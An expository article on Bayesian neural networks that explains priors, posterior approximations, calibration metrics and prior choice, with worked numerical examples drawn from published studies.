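# Prior choice in Bayesian neural networks, and pretrained weights as priors for a Bayesian output layer

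## Bayesian neural networks, priors and calibration

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The distribution that a modeller assigns before using the current data is the prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, and the network's prediction is an average over the posterior. If plausible weights give different predictions for an input, the average is less confident, which shows the user that the prediction is uncertain. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the first half of the 1990s. Its two main difficulties are still that nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly and that nobody has a principled way to choose a prior for millions of weights that have no individual meaning.

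### Weights and confident mistakes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Layer $\ell$ computes $h^{(\ell)} = \phi(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)})$, where $h^{(0)}$ is the input and $\phi$ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of the last hidden layer are called features, and the output layer combines them linearly using its own weight matrix. In a classifier, this gives one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the network assigns high probability to the correct labels in the training set.

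Ordinary training does not guarantee that a classifier's outputs, which add up to one, are its actual probabilities of being right. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from work by Hein and colleagues. When every pixel value in a training image is multiplied by a growing number, the confidence of a ReLU classifier climbs towards 100%, even though the input looks less and less like anything in the training set. This happens because a ReLU network is linear along any such path far from the data, so the gap between its logits grows in proportion to the distance. A gap of 1 between two logits gives a confidence of 73%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

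Another, simpler cause is that many different weight settings fit the same training data about equally well but can disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Two training runs that start from different random weights will usually end at different settings. Ordinary training keeps only one of these settings, so it loses the information about where they disagree.

### Bayes' rule for weights

Write $w$ for all the weights together and $D$ for the training data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed labels. Bayes' rule is then

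$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The denominator, known as the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on $w$, so the posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior. For a new input $x$, the predictive distribution of the label $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w \mid D).$$

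The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so practitioners draw $M$ weight settings from the posterior and take an unweighted average of the resulting predictions. More probable settings already appear more often among the draws, so weighting the predictions by posterior probability would count that probability twice.

A model with a single weight shows all this without approximation. Let $y = wx$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where $w$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\gamma$, the prior scale. If four observations at $x = 1$ have an average $y$ of 2, the posterior is Gaussian with variance $1/(\gamma^{-2} + 4)$ and mean $8/(\gamma^{-2} + 4)$. A prior scale of 1 gives a posterior mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.45, while a prior scale of 0.5 gives a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.35. On the same data, the narrower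 prior moves the estimate much closer to zero and reduces its uncertainty. With 400 observations and the same average, the two means are 1.995 and 1.980, so the choice of prior scale hardly matters.

Even a large dataset often doesn't outweigh the prior in a neural network, because modern networks usually have many more weights than training examples. The data then provide no information about some directions in weight space, and the prior alone determines the posterior in those directions.

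### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

Most people who train networks already use a prior, whether or not they think of it as one. The most probable weights under the posterior, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, minimise $-\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$. For a classifier, the first term is the usual cross-entropy loss summed over the $N$ training examples. With a zero-mean Gaussian prior of scale $\gamma$ on every weight, the second term is $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\gamma^2$ plus a constant. So

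$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \left[\, \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(w) + \frac{1}{2\gamma^2} \lVert w \rVert^2 \right],$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on example $n$. This is training with weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, and Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, give the correspondence in this form. A strong penalty is a narrow prior.

The conversion is easy to get wrong by a factor of $N$. The formula uses the summed loss, whereas training code commonly minimises the mean loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$. Dividing the whole objective by $N$ gives

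$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N\gamma^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\lambda}}.$$

With 50,000 training images and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the implied prior scale is 0.2. The same $\lambda$ on 500 images implies a prior scale of 2. Anyone who copies a decay setting from one project to another therefore changes the prior without noticing. (If the code's penalty is $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, without the half, the prior scale is $1/\sqrt{2N\lambda}$.)

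Other penalties correspond to other priors. A Laplace prior on the weights, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, leads to a penalty on their absolute values, and a flat prior leads to no penalty. But as Arbel and colleagues point out, finding the most probable weights is not yet Bayesian prediction. It yields a single set of weights, without the averaging over other plausible sets that would reveal where their predictions disagree.

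### Three ways of approximating the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a sequence of weight settings, each a random modification of the one before. In the long run, the sequence visits every region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most exact version used for neural networks. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is minus the log-posterior. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, uses gradients of the loss to simulate its motion for a set time, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation.

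Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) requires an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to sample from the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier. They recommend a simulated time of $\pi\gamma/2$ per sample, where $\gamma$ is the prior scale, because they argue that the prior tends to determine the scale of the posterior in large networks. With a prior scale of 0.45 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, each sample takes about 70,000 gradients over the full dataset. Larger steps reduce the computation but make the simulation less accurate, and the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at that step size to 12.5% at a step size 50 times larger. The chains also did not fully converge. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard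 check that separate chains agree, but some individual weights failed it badly. HMC is therefore better treated as the best available reference than as the exact answer. Newer samplers need less computation because they start from already trained networks and run several chains from different starting points. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) extends this approach to small batches of data.

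Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The modeller picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, $q$ consists of independent Gaussians, one per weight, each with its own mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to fit these with ordinary gradient descent, by maximising

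$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w) \,\Vert\, p(w)\right).$$

The expected log-likelihood rewards weights that fit the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, penalises departures from the prior. At each training step the algorithm draws random noise $\epsilon_j$, sets $w_j = m_j + s_j\epsilon_j$, computes the usual gradients at those weights and uses them to update both $m_j$ and $s_j$. That doubles the number of trainable parameters. For a zero-mean Gaussian prior the penalty works out as

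$$\sum_j \left[ \log\frac{\gamma}{s_j} + \frac{s_j^2 + m_j^2}{2\gamma^2} - \frac{1}{2} \right],$$

in which $m_j^2/2\gamma^2$ is weight decay again, now acting on the means. What the method gives up is structure. Independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights, and they typically settle around one of the posterior's many peaks. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, came closer to HMC's predictive distribution than standard variational inference did, even though many researchers regard ensembles as a non-Bayesian method.

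The Laplace approximation begins where ordinary training ends. Near $w_{\text{MAP}}$ the penalised loss is roughly a bowl, and a bowl-shaped negative log-posterior corresponds to a Gaussian. The approximation is therefore a Gaussian centred on $w_{\text{MAP}}$ whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix

$$H = \gamma^{-2} I + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla^2 \ell_n(w_{\text{MAP}}).$$

The Laplace approximation models the posterior as a Gaussian around the trained weights, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply. It needs only the curvature at the end of training, so a user can apply it to a network that somebody else trained, which is much of its appeal. Daxberger and colleagues built a software library to do this. The full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a million weights, so in practice people keep only its diagonal or certain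 blocks, or treat only the output layer as Bayesian. A Gaussian around one solution also contains no information about the other solutions that training might have found.

The prior's influence is easy to see in both Gaussian methods. If the data carry no information about a weight, the mean-field optimum is $m_j = 0$ and $s_j = \gamma$, and the Laplace variance is $\gamma^2$, so the posterior width for that weight equals the prior scale. Poor uncertainty estimates can also come from the approximation rather than the prior. Telling these two causes apart is a large part of the dispute over cold posteriors, which researchers sharpen artificially with a temperature below 1.

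### Epistemic uncertainty and data noise

In the earlier one-weight model with a prior scale of 1 and four observations, the predictive variance at $x = 10$ is 21, of which 20 comes from uncertainty about the weight and 1 from the noise. With 400 observations, the weight's contribution falls to 0.25, while the noise still contributes 1. Uncertainty that more data could remove is called epistemic uncertainty. Data noise, such as sensor error or disagreement among the people who label the images, remains however much data is collected. Many authors call it aleatoric uncertainty.

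In classification, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can produce the same averaged prediction. Suppose that two draws of the weights from the posterior give one image a 99% and a 1% probability of showing a cat, and that both draws give another image 50%. The averaged prediction is 50% for both images, but the draws disagree only about the first. A common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, which is highest when a prediction is evenly split and zero when it is certain. The entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. This difference is large for the first image and zero for the second.

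Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between noise and ignorance a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the choice of model and inputs.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. A wide posterior does not guarantee this. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, treats overconfidence as the worse fault because it creates a false sense of security.

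The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ test predictions into bins $B_i$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{N}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|.$$

Here is an invented two-class model with 1,000 test predictions and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
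|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.65 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.65–0.85 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.85–1.00 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.075. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but the total does not show the direction of these errors. The total also depends on the bins. Pooling all 1,000 predictions into one bin gives a mean confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.755, so the same model's ECE drops to 0.055. ECE figures from papers that use different bins are therefore not directly comparable.

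It is useful to check the direction of the calibration error as well as its size, because neural networks are not always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image classifiers tend to be underconfident on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, when the test images resemble the training images. ConvNeXt, one of these classifiers, reached 86.2% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of 0.038. Other models are still overconfident. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work in which the stated confidence of models that answer questions about images was nearly 100% for objects that were not there. A method that only lowers confidence would help these models but make the underconfident classifiers' calibration worse.

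A useless model can also have a low ECE. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Model A gives every patient a 20% probability of being ill. It always predicts "healthy" with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Model B gives 750 patients a 4% probability, and 30 of them are ill. It gives the other 250 a 68% probability, and 170 of them are ill. Its ECE is also zero, but unlike model A, a doctor could use it to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

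Two other measures do distinguish these models. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p(y_n \mid x_n)$, where $p(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability the model assigned to the true answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1 for each class. Lower values are better for both.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
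|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Model B | 0.89 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.083 |

NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by predicting the true probabilities. They differ mainly in how they treat disasters. Giving the true answer a probability of 0.001 costs 6.9 in NLL, and the cost has no upper limit as the probability approaches zero, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1. (That is for the version that averages over classes; some papers add the classes up instead, which doubles the score in a two-class problem.)

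When the target is a number rather than a class, NLL carries over directly. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + (y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2\right]$, which punishes both a narrow prediction that misses and a needlessly wide one. The counterpart of the confidence-accuracy comparison is interval coverage, the fraction of true values that fall inside the model's stated intervals. Intervals with a nominal level of 90% should contain about 90% of them. Coverage has the same weakness as ECE, since a model can reach 90% with the same very wide interval for every input. The interval score therefore charges for width too. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$, it is

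$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\, 0),$$

and lower is better. At the 90% level a miss costs 20 times its distance. If the true value is 15, an interval from 10 to 14 scores 4 + 20 = 24, and an interval from 8 to 16 scores 8. Had the true value been 12, the narrower interval would have won by 4 to 8.

All these measures compare predictions with true answers. Out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data, may have no right answer among the model's classes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given a photograph of a shoe. The model should be more uncertain about such inputs than about familiar ones, and the standard measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a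 randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two out-of-distribution inputs score 0.3 and 0.6, the out-of-distribution input scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, a model can have an excellent AUROC and badly calibrated probabilities, or the reverse. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that good calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour once the data change.

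These measures can show that a prior was bad, but not how to choose a good one. Blundell and colleagues tried learning the prior's parameters during training, but got worse results. Because there are few of these parameters, they adapted quickly to the poor weights at the start of training, and the prior then penalised moves away from those weights. Two practical questions remain. The first is how much the prior affects a real network, where thousands of examples constrain some directions in weight space and none constrain others. The second is whether an already trained network can supply the prior, either by using its weights as the prior's centre or by fixing its features so that only the output layer needs a prior.

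## Choosing a prior and seeing what it implies

A prior affects predictions through the weights that the training data leave undetermined. A linear model with two weights shows this exactly, and the same mechanism can severely reduce the accuracy of an image classifier.

### Two weights, one of them unobserved

Let $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.25, and give both weights independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance 1. The training set has 24 points, all with features $(1, 0)$. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the inverse of the posterior covariance matrix is

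$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2} I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n} x_n x_n^\top,$$

where $\gamma^2$ is the prior variance and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. For the first weight this comes to $1 + 24/0.25 = 97$, so its posterior variance is 1/97. The second weight multiplies zero at every training point, the sum adds nothing to its entry, and its posterior variance is still 1. Now raise the prior variance to 100.

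| | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance of $w_1$ | 0.0103 | 0.0104 |
| Posterior variance of $w_2$ | 1 | 100 |
| Predictive variance at $(1, 0)$ | 0.2603 | 0.2604 |
| Predictive variance at $(1, 1)$ | 1.26 | 100.26 |

Comparing the two priors on test points like the training points would show no difference. At $(1, 1)$, however, the standard deviation is 1.1 under one prior and 10 under the other. The data don't favour either value, and another million points at $(1, 0)$ would not change that.

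The data can also leave a combination of weights undetermined, even when every weight appears in every training prediction. If all 24 points had features $(1, 1)$, the data would determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ but give no information about the difference $w_1 - w_2$. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the sum would have a posterior variance of 0.01, while the difference would keep its prior variance of 2.

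### The same effect in an image classifier

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produced an awkward result in 2021. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer network with HMC was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the same network with ordinary training. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, which a person can still recognise, it reached 44% and the ordinary network 69%. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights like $w_2$. (Covariate shift means that the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, while the relation between input and label stays the same.)

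Their simplest case is MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel has no effect on the likelihood, so if the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. Each posterior sample therefore gives the weight a random value drawn from the prior, whereas ordinary training with weight decay shrinks it to zero. If noise at test time makes the border pixels nonzero, the ordinary network's output doesn't change, but the Bayesian network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. With a prior variance of 0.01, which Izmailov and colleagues used on MNIST, a hundred such pixels with value 1 would add a random term with variance 1 to the input of every first-layer hidden unit.

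The two-weight model understates the problem in one respect. Its posterior mean for $w_2$ is zero, so the average prediction at $(1, 1)$ is the same as if the weight were zero, and only the spread grows. In a nonlinear network, averaging over the posterior can also shift the prediction. For example, a ReLU unit with a single input $x$ and a weight drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation $\gamma$ has an average output of $\gamma|x|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4 when $\gamma$ and $x$ are both 1. With the weight at zero, the output is 0.

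Black border pixels would be easy to remove. Izmailov and colleagues proved the general version, which corresponds to the $(1,1)$ example: if some linear combination of the inputs is constant across the training set, the first-layer weights keep their prior along that direction. In convolutional layers the same holds for the small image patches that each filter covers. Shifting an image leaves its patches much as they were and does little harm, whereas random noise varies in every direction and does a lot. Their accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST fit this account only partly:

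| Test images | Ordinary training | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Added stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The cruder approximation often did better than HMC. The $(1,1)$ example shows why. Independent Gaussians cannot represent a narrow sum next to a wide difference, so the mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of 1/97 and the difference a variance of 0.02, about a hundredth of the correct value. That is a bad approximation of the posterior, but it keeps random numbers out of the predictions. (It offers no help with the border pixels, where each unused weight stands alone and the mean-field fit reproduces the prior.)

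Small training sets cause a similar problem, because there are many directions in which a few examples don't vary. With 50 MNIST images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and ordinary training reached 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

Lower accuracy would matter less if the model's confidence fell to match. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian networks had somewhat better log-likelihood and ECE on average than single ordinary networks. But under heavy corruption they were much worse than deep ensembles on both measures, and for pixelation and one kind of noise they were also worse than a single network.

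### Scale

The first choice is the prior scale, and the effect of a fixed value such as 1 depends on the architecture. Suppose a hidden layer has $H$ units with outputs $h_j$, and the next layer computes $f = \sum_j v_j h_j$, where the weights $v_j$ have independent priors with variance $\gamma^2$. The prior variance of $f$ is then $\gamma^2 \sum_j h_j^2$, which grows in proportion to $H$. In a ReLU network with unit prior variance and 512 units per layer, each further layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by 16, so three layers multiply it by about 4,000.

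Radford Neal's remedy was to divide the prior variance by the layer width, so that the prior on $f$ no longer depends on how many units the layer has. ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero, so a variance of $2/H$ keeps the signal the same size from layer to layer. This is called He scaling, after its use in setting initial weights. Some code does the division inside the network instead. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) divides each layer's weighted sum by the square root of the number of inputs, so a standard Gaussian prior in its notation is already scaled by width. It is worth checking for this division before copying a prior from a paper.

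Width scaling also leads to the best-understood result about these priors. The sum $f$ has $H$ independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows. The same goes for its values at several inputs jointly. The limit is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. For one hidden layer, Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, gives it as

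$$k(x, x') = \sigma_v^2\, \mathbb{E}_{w,b}\left[\phi(w^\top x + b)\,\phi(w^\top x' + b)\right] + \sigma_c^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinearity, $w$ and $b$ are a hidden unit's weights and bias, the output weights have variance $\sigma_v^2/H$, and $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the output bias. For deeper networks one applies the same formula layer by layer.

This makes it possible to calculate what a prior implies without sampling anything. For ReLU layers with He scaling and no biases, if two inputs have correlation $\rho$ at one layer, their correlation at the next is

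$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\right].$$

Two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. The prior on a deep network therefore favours functions that give nearly the same output for inputs of the same size, however different those inputs are. Tran and colleagues show a related effect in tanh networks, where functions drawn from the prior flatten into horizontal lines as the depth increases from two layers to eight.

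As the layer widens, the variance of each weight goes to zero and no hidden unit matters individually. This is a drawback of the limit, because people usually choose a neural network for the useful features its hidden units learn. Fortuin recalls MacKay asking whether the field had "thrown the baby out with the bath water".

### Family

The Gaussian is the default because it is easy to compute with, matches weight decay and has the limit just described. The alternatives mostly differ in how often they produce large weights. The table gives the share of weights in two ranges. The first three distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The Cauchy has no finite variance, so its scale parameter is set to 1.

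| Prior | Weights within 0.1 of zero | Weights beyond 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 8.0% | 0.006% |
| Laplace | 13.2% | 0.35% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 12.6% | 0.62% |
| Cauchy | 6.3% | 15.6% |

A Laplace prior suits a modeller who thinks that most weights are negligible and a few are large. The most probable weights under the posterior can be exactly zero, but weights drawn from the posterior are not, so the prior does not give a sparse Bayesian network. A Student-t prior suits a modeller who would use a Gaussian but is unsure of its variance, because averaging the Gaussian over an inverse-gamma distribution for the variance yields a Student-t. Fortuin and others measured the weights of trained networks and found heavier tails than a Gaussian's in many layers, which counts in favour of both priors.

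The central limit theorem does not apply with a Cauchy prior. A sum of $H$ Cauchy variables is as wide as $H$ times one of them, so the modeller has to divide the scale by $H$ rather than $\sqrt{H}$. A few very large weights then dominate the sum even in an infinitely wide layer, so individual hidden units remain important. The horseshoe prior uses the half-Cauchy distribution, which is the positive half of the Cauchy. It gives weight $i$ a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\tau\sigma_i$, where the shared factor $\tau$ and the individual factor $\sigma_i$ both have half-Cauchy priors. A small $\tau$ can shrink the layer's weights overall while a few weights with large $\sigma_i$ stay large. Fortuin lists feature selection, network compression and genomics among the horseshoe's uses. In genomics, researchers often know roughly how much signal to look for.

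None of this fixes the problem with unused directions. Izmailov and colleagues tried Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t priors, plus a family with adjustable tails, at many scales on MNIST. The Student-t did better than the Gaussian on rotated and shifted digits, but every family did badly on digits with Gaussian noise, fog or changed brightness. This is expected because a weight that the data don't constrain is random under any of these priors.

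### Structure

A prior can also treat some weights differently from others. The mildest form gives each layer its own prior scale, which is reasonable because layers differ in width and the last one sets the size of the outputs. The modeller can choose these scales by hand, put a prior on them, or set them using the marginal likelihood.

Another option is to correlate the weights. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a prior that favours similar values for neighbouring weights in an image filter is reasonable. A full covariance matrix is impractically large, with 62.5 billion entries for a layer of 500 by 500 weights. A matrix-valued Gaussian instead uses one covariance matrix for the rows and one for the columns, which together have half a million entries.

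Izmailov and colleagues designed the EmpCov prior to address the failure they had found. It gives each first-layer unit's weights the covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior is therefore wide in directions where the inputs vary and has a variance of only $\epsilon$ in directions where they never vary. It depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. EmpCov improved accuracy on most corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, often to about the level of deep ensembles, although ordinary training was still more accurate on images with altered contrast.

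The improvement depends on the assumption that features whose weights get a narrow prior are noise. In the two-weight model, the same idea would give $w_2$ a prior variance near zero, and the predictive variance at $(1, 1)$ would fall from 1.26 to about 0.26. That lower variance is right if the second feature is noise, but badly overconfident if it matters. The prior also failed in a test where the training images had ten added pixels that gave away the label and the test images did not. A fully connected network reached 87.0% accuracy with EmpCov and 90.8% with a plain Gaussian, and its log-likelihood was also worse with EmpCov. The ten pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov gave their weights a wide prior.

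Trace-class priors start from a different complaint. Under width scaling, nobody can add units to a layer without shrinking the prior on all the existing weights. Sell and Singh (2020), in *Trace-class Gaussian priors for Bayesian learning of neural networks with MCMC*, number the units in each layer and make the variances fall with the number:

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(w^{(1)}_{ij}\bigr) = \frac{\sigma^2}{i^{\alpha}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\bigl(w^{(\ell)}_{ij}\bigr) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(ij)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for later layers,}$$

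where $i$ is the receiving unit, $j$ the sending unit and $\sigma^2$ may differ between layers. In the first layer $j$ is an input, and the formula leaves it out so that no input gets special treatment. The name refers to the condition $\alpha > 1$, under which the variances have a finite sum even for infinitely many units. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the tenth unit's first-layer weights have 3% of the first unit's variance, and the first hundred units account for 92% of the total in an infinitely wide layer. Further units are a small refinement, and the early ones keep weights of a fixed size. An $\alpha$ close to 1 suits a modeller who thinks that many units need large weights.

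The numbering also helps by breaking a symmetry among the hidden units. Swapping two units and all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 50 units has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ equivalent arrangements. Under a prior with equal variances, these are all equally probable, and the posterior contains a copy of every peak for each one. Under a trace-class prior, arrangements with the large weights in the early units are more probable. So far, there is more evidence that the prior is convenient than that it improves accuracy. In a groundwater problem with 33 noisy measurements, Sell and Singh found that their prior and a standard series-based prior predicted about equally well. But the series becomes unmanageable with many inputs, whereas the network prior worked for a control task with 17 inputs.

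The ordering can also help in choosing which weights to treat as Bayesian when there isn't enough compute for all of them. Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, train a network normally, rank its units by the size of their incoming weights and do Bayesian inference only for the top few. In their test on a noisy sine curve, 13 or 46 of the network's roughly 2,700 weights were Bayesian. They report uncertainty comparable to that of the full Bayesian network.

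### Why weight priors are hard to interpret

Statisticians normally choose a prior by asking what values of a parameter are plausible. This question has no answer for a single weight in a neural network. ReLU satisfies $\phi(cx) = c\,\phi(x)$ for any positive $c$, so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged.

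A unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes $3\,\phi(2x) = 6\,\phi(x)$. Units with weights 6 and 1, or 0.1 and 60, contribute the same function, so no data could distinguish them. A standard Gaussian prior nevertheless gives the pair (2, 3) a density about 160,000 times that of the pair (6, 1). Large weights do not imply a complicated function, so a prior that penalises large weights does not directly penalise complicated functions.

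The same symmetry applies to the scales of whole layers. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the prior scales of the two layers. The prior over functions depends only on the product $\gamma_1\gamma_2$, so scales of 0.1 and 10 give the same prior over functions as scales of 1 and 1. With more layers, it depends on the product of all the scales, so doubling the scale in each of ten layers makes the outputs about a thousand times as large.

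High dimension also makes a standard Gaussian prior more informative than it looks. The prior allows each weight to be positive or negative, large or small, but with a million weights, the length of the whole weight vector is 1,000, give or take about 1. Fortuin argues against calling such priors uninformative because nearly all the probability lies in a thin spherical shell, and there is rarely a reason to believe that good networks lie there.

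### Priors on functions

If people have better intuitions about functions than about weights, they could state the prior in terms of functions and work backwards. Tran and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process whose kernel is

$$k(x, x') = a^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{l^2}\right).$$

The amplitude $a$ is the typical size of the function's values, and the lengthscale $l$ is the distance over which they change noticeably. Someone who knows the problem can often suggest both. The method then adjusts the prior on the weights until the network's functions resemble draws from this process:

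1. Pick a set of inputs, partly from the training data and partly at random.
2. Draw functions from the Gaussian process and from the network's current prior, and evaluate both at those inputs.
3. Estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, roughly the average distance one would have to move the values of one to turn it into the other. A small auxiliary network does the estimating.
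4. Change the prior's parameters, for example the variance in each layer, by a gradient step that reduces the distance, and repeat.

Matching the prior uses no labels, and the computation required depends on the number of chosen inputs, not the size of the dataset. Tran and colleagues then sampled from the posterior with a small-batch version of HMC. The table gives their accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-10. The "hierarchical" priors put an inverse-gamma distribution on the variance in each layer, and "matched" means adjusted to the Gaussian process.

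| Network | Standard Gaussian | Matched Gaussian | Hierarchical | Matched hierarchical | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 74.7%, 0.748 | 75.2%, 0.736 | 75.2%, 0.721 | 76.5%, 0.695 | 71.1%, 0.855 |
| PreResNet-20 | 85.3%, 0.498 | 86.9%, 0.429 | 87.3%, 0.409 | 88.2%, 0.381 | 87.8%, 0.393 |
| VGG-16 | 81.5%, 0.581 | 83.3%, 0.518 | 86.0%, 0.435 | 87.0%, 0.413 | 82.0%, 0.776 |

The matched hierarchical prior performs best in every row, but matching accounts for only part of the gain. On VGG-16, switching from the standard Gaussian to the unmatched hierarchical prior added 4.6 percentage points, and matching added another 1.0. On PreResNet-20, the corresponding gains were 1.9 and 0.9 points. Learning each layer's scale takes much less work than matching and gave most of the benefit in the two larger networks, but matching contributed more in the small LeNet-5.

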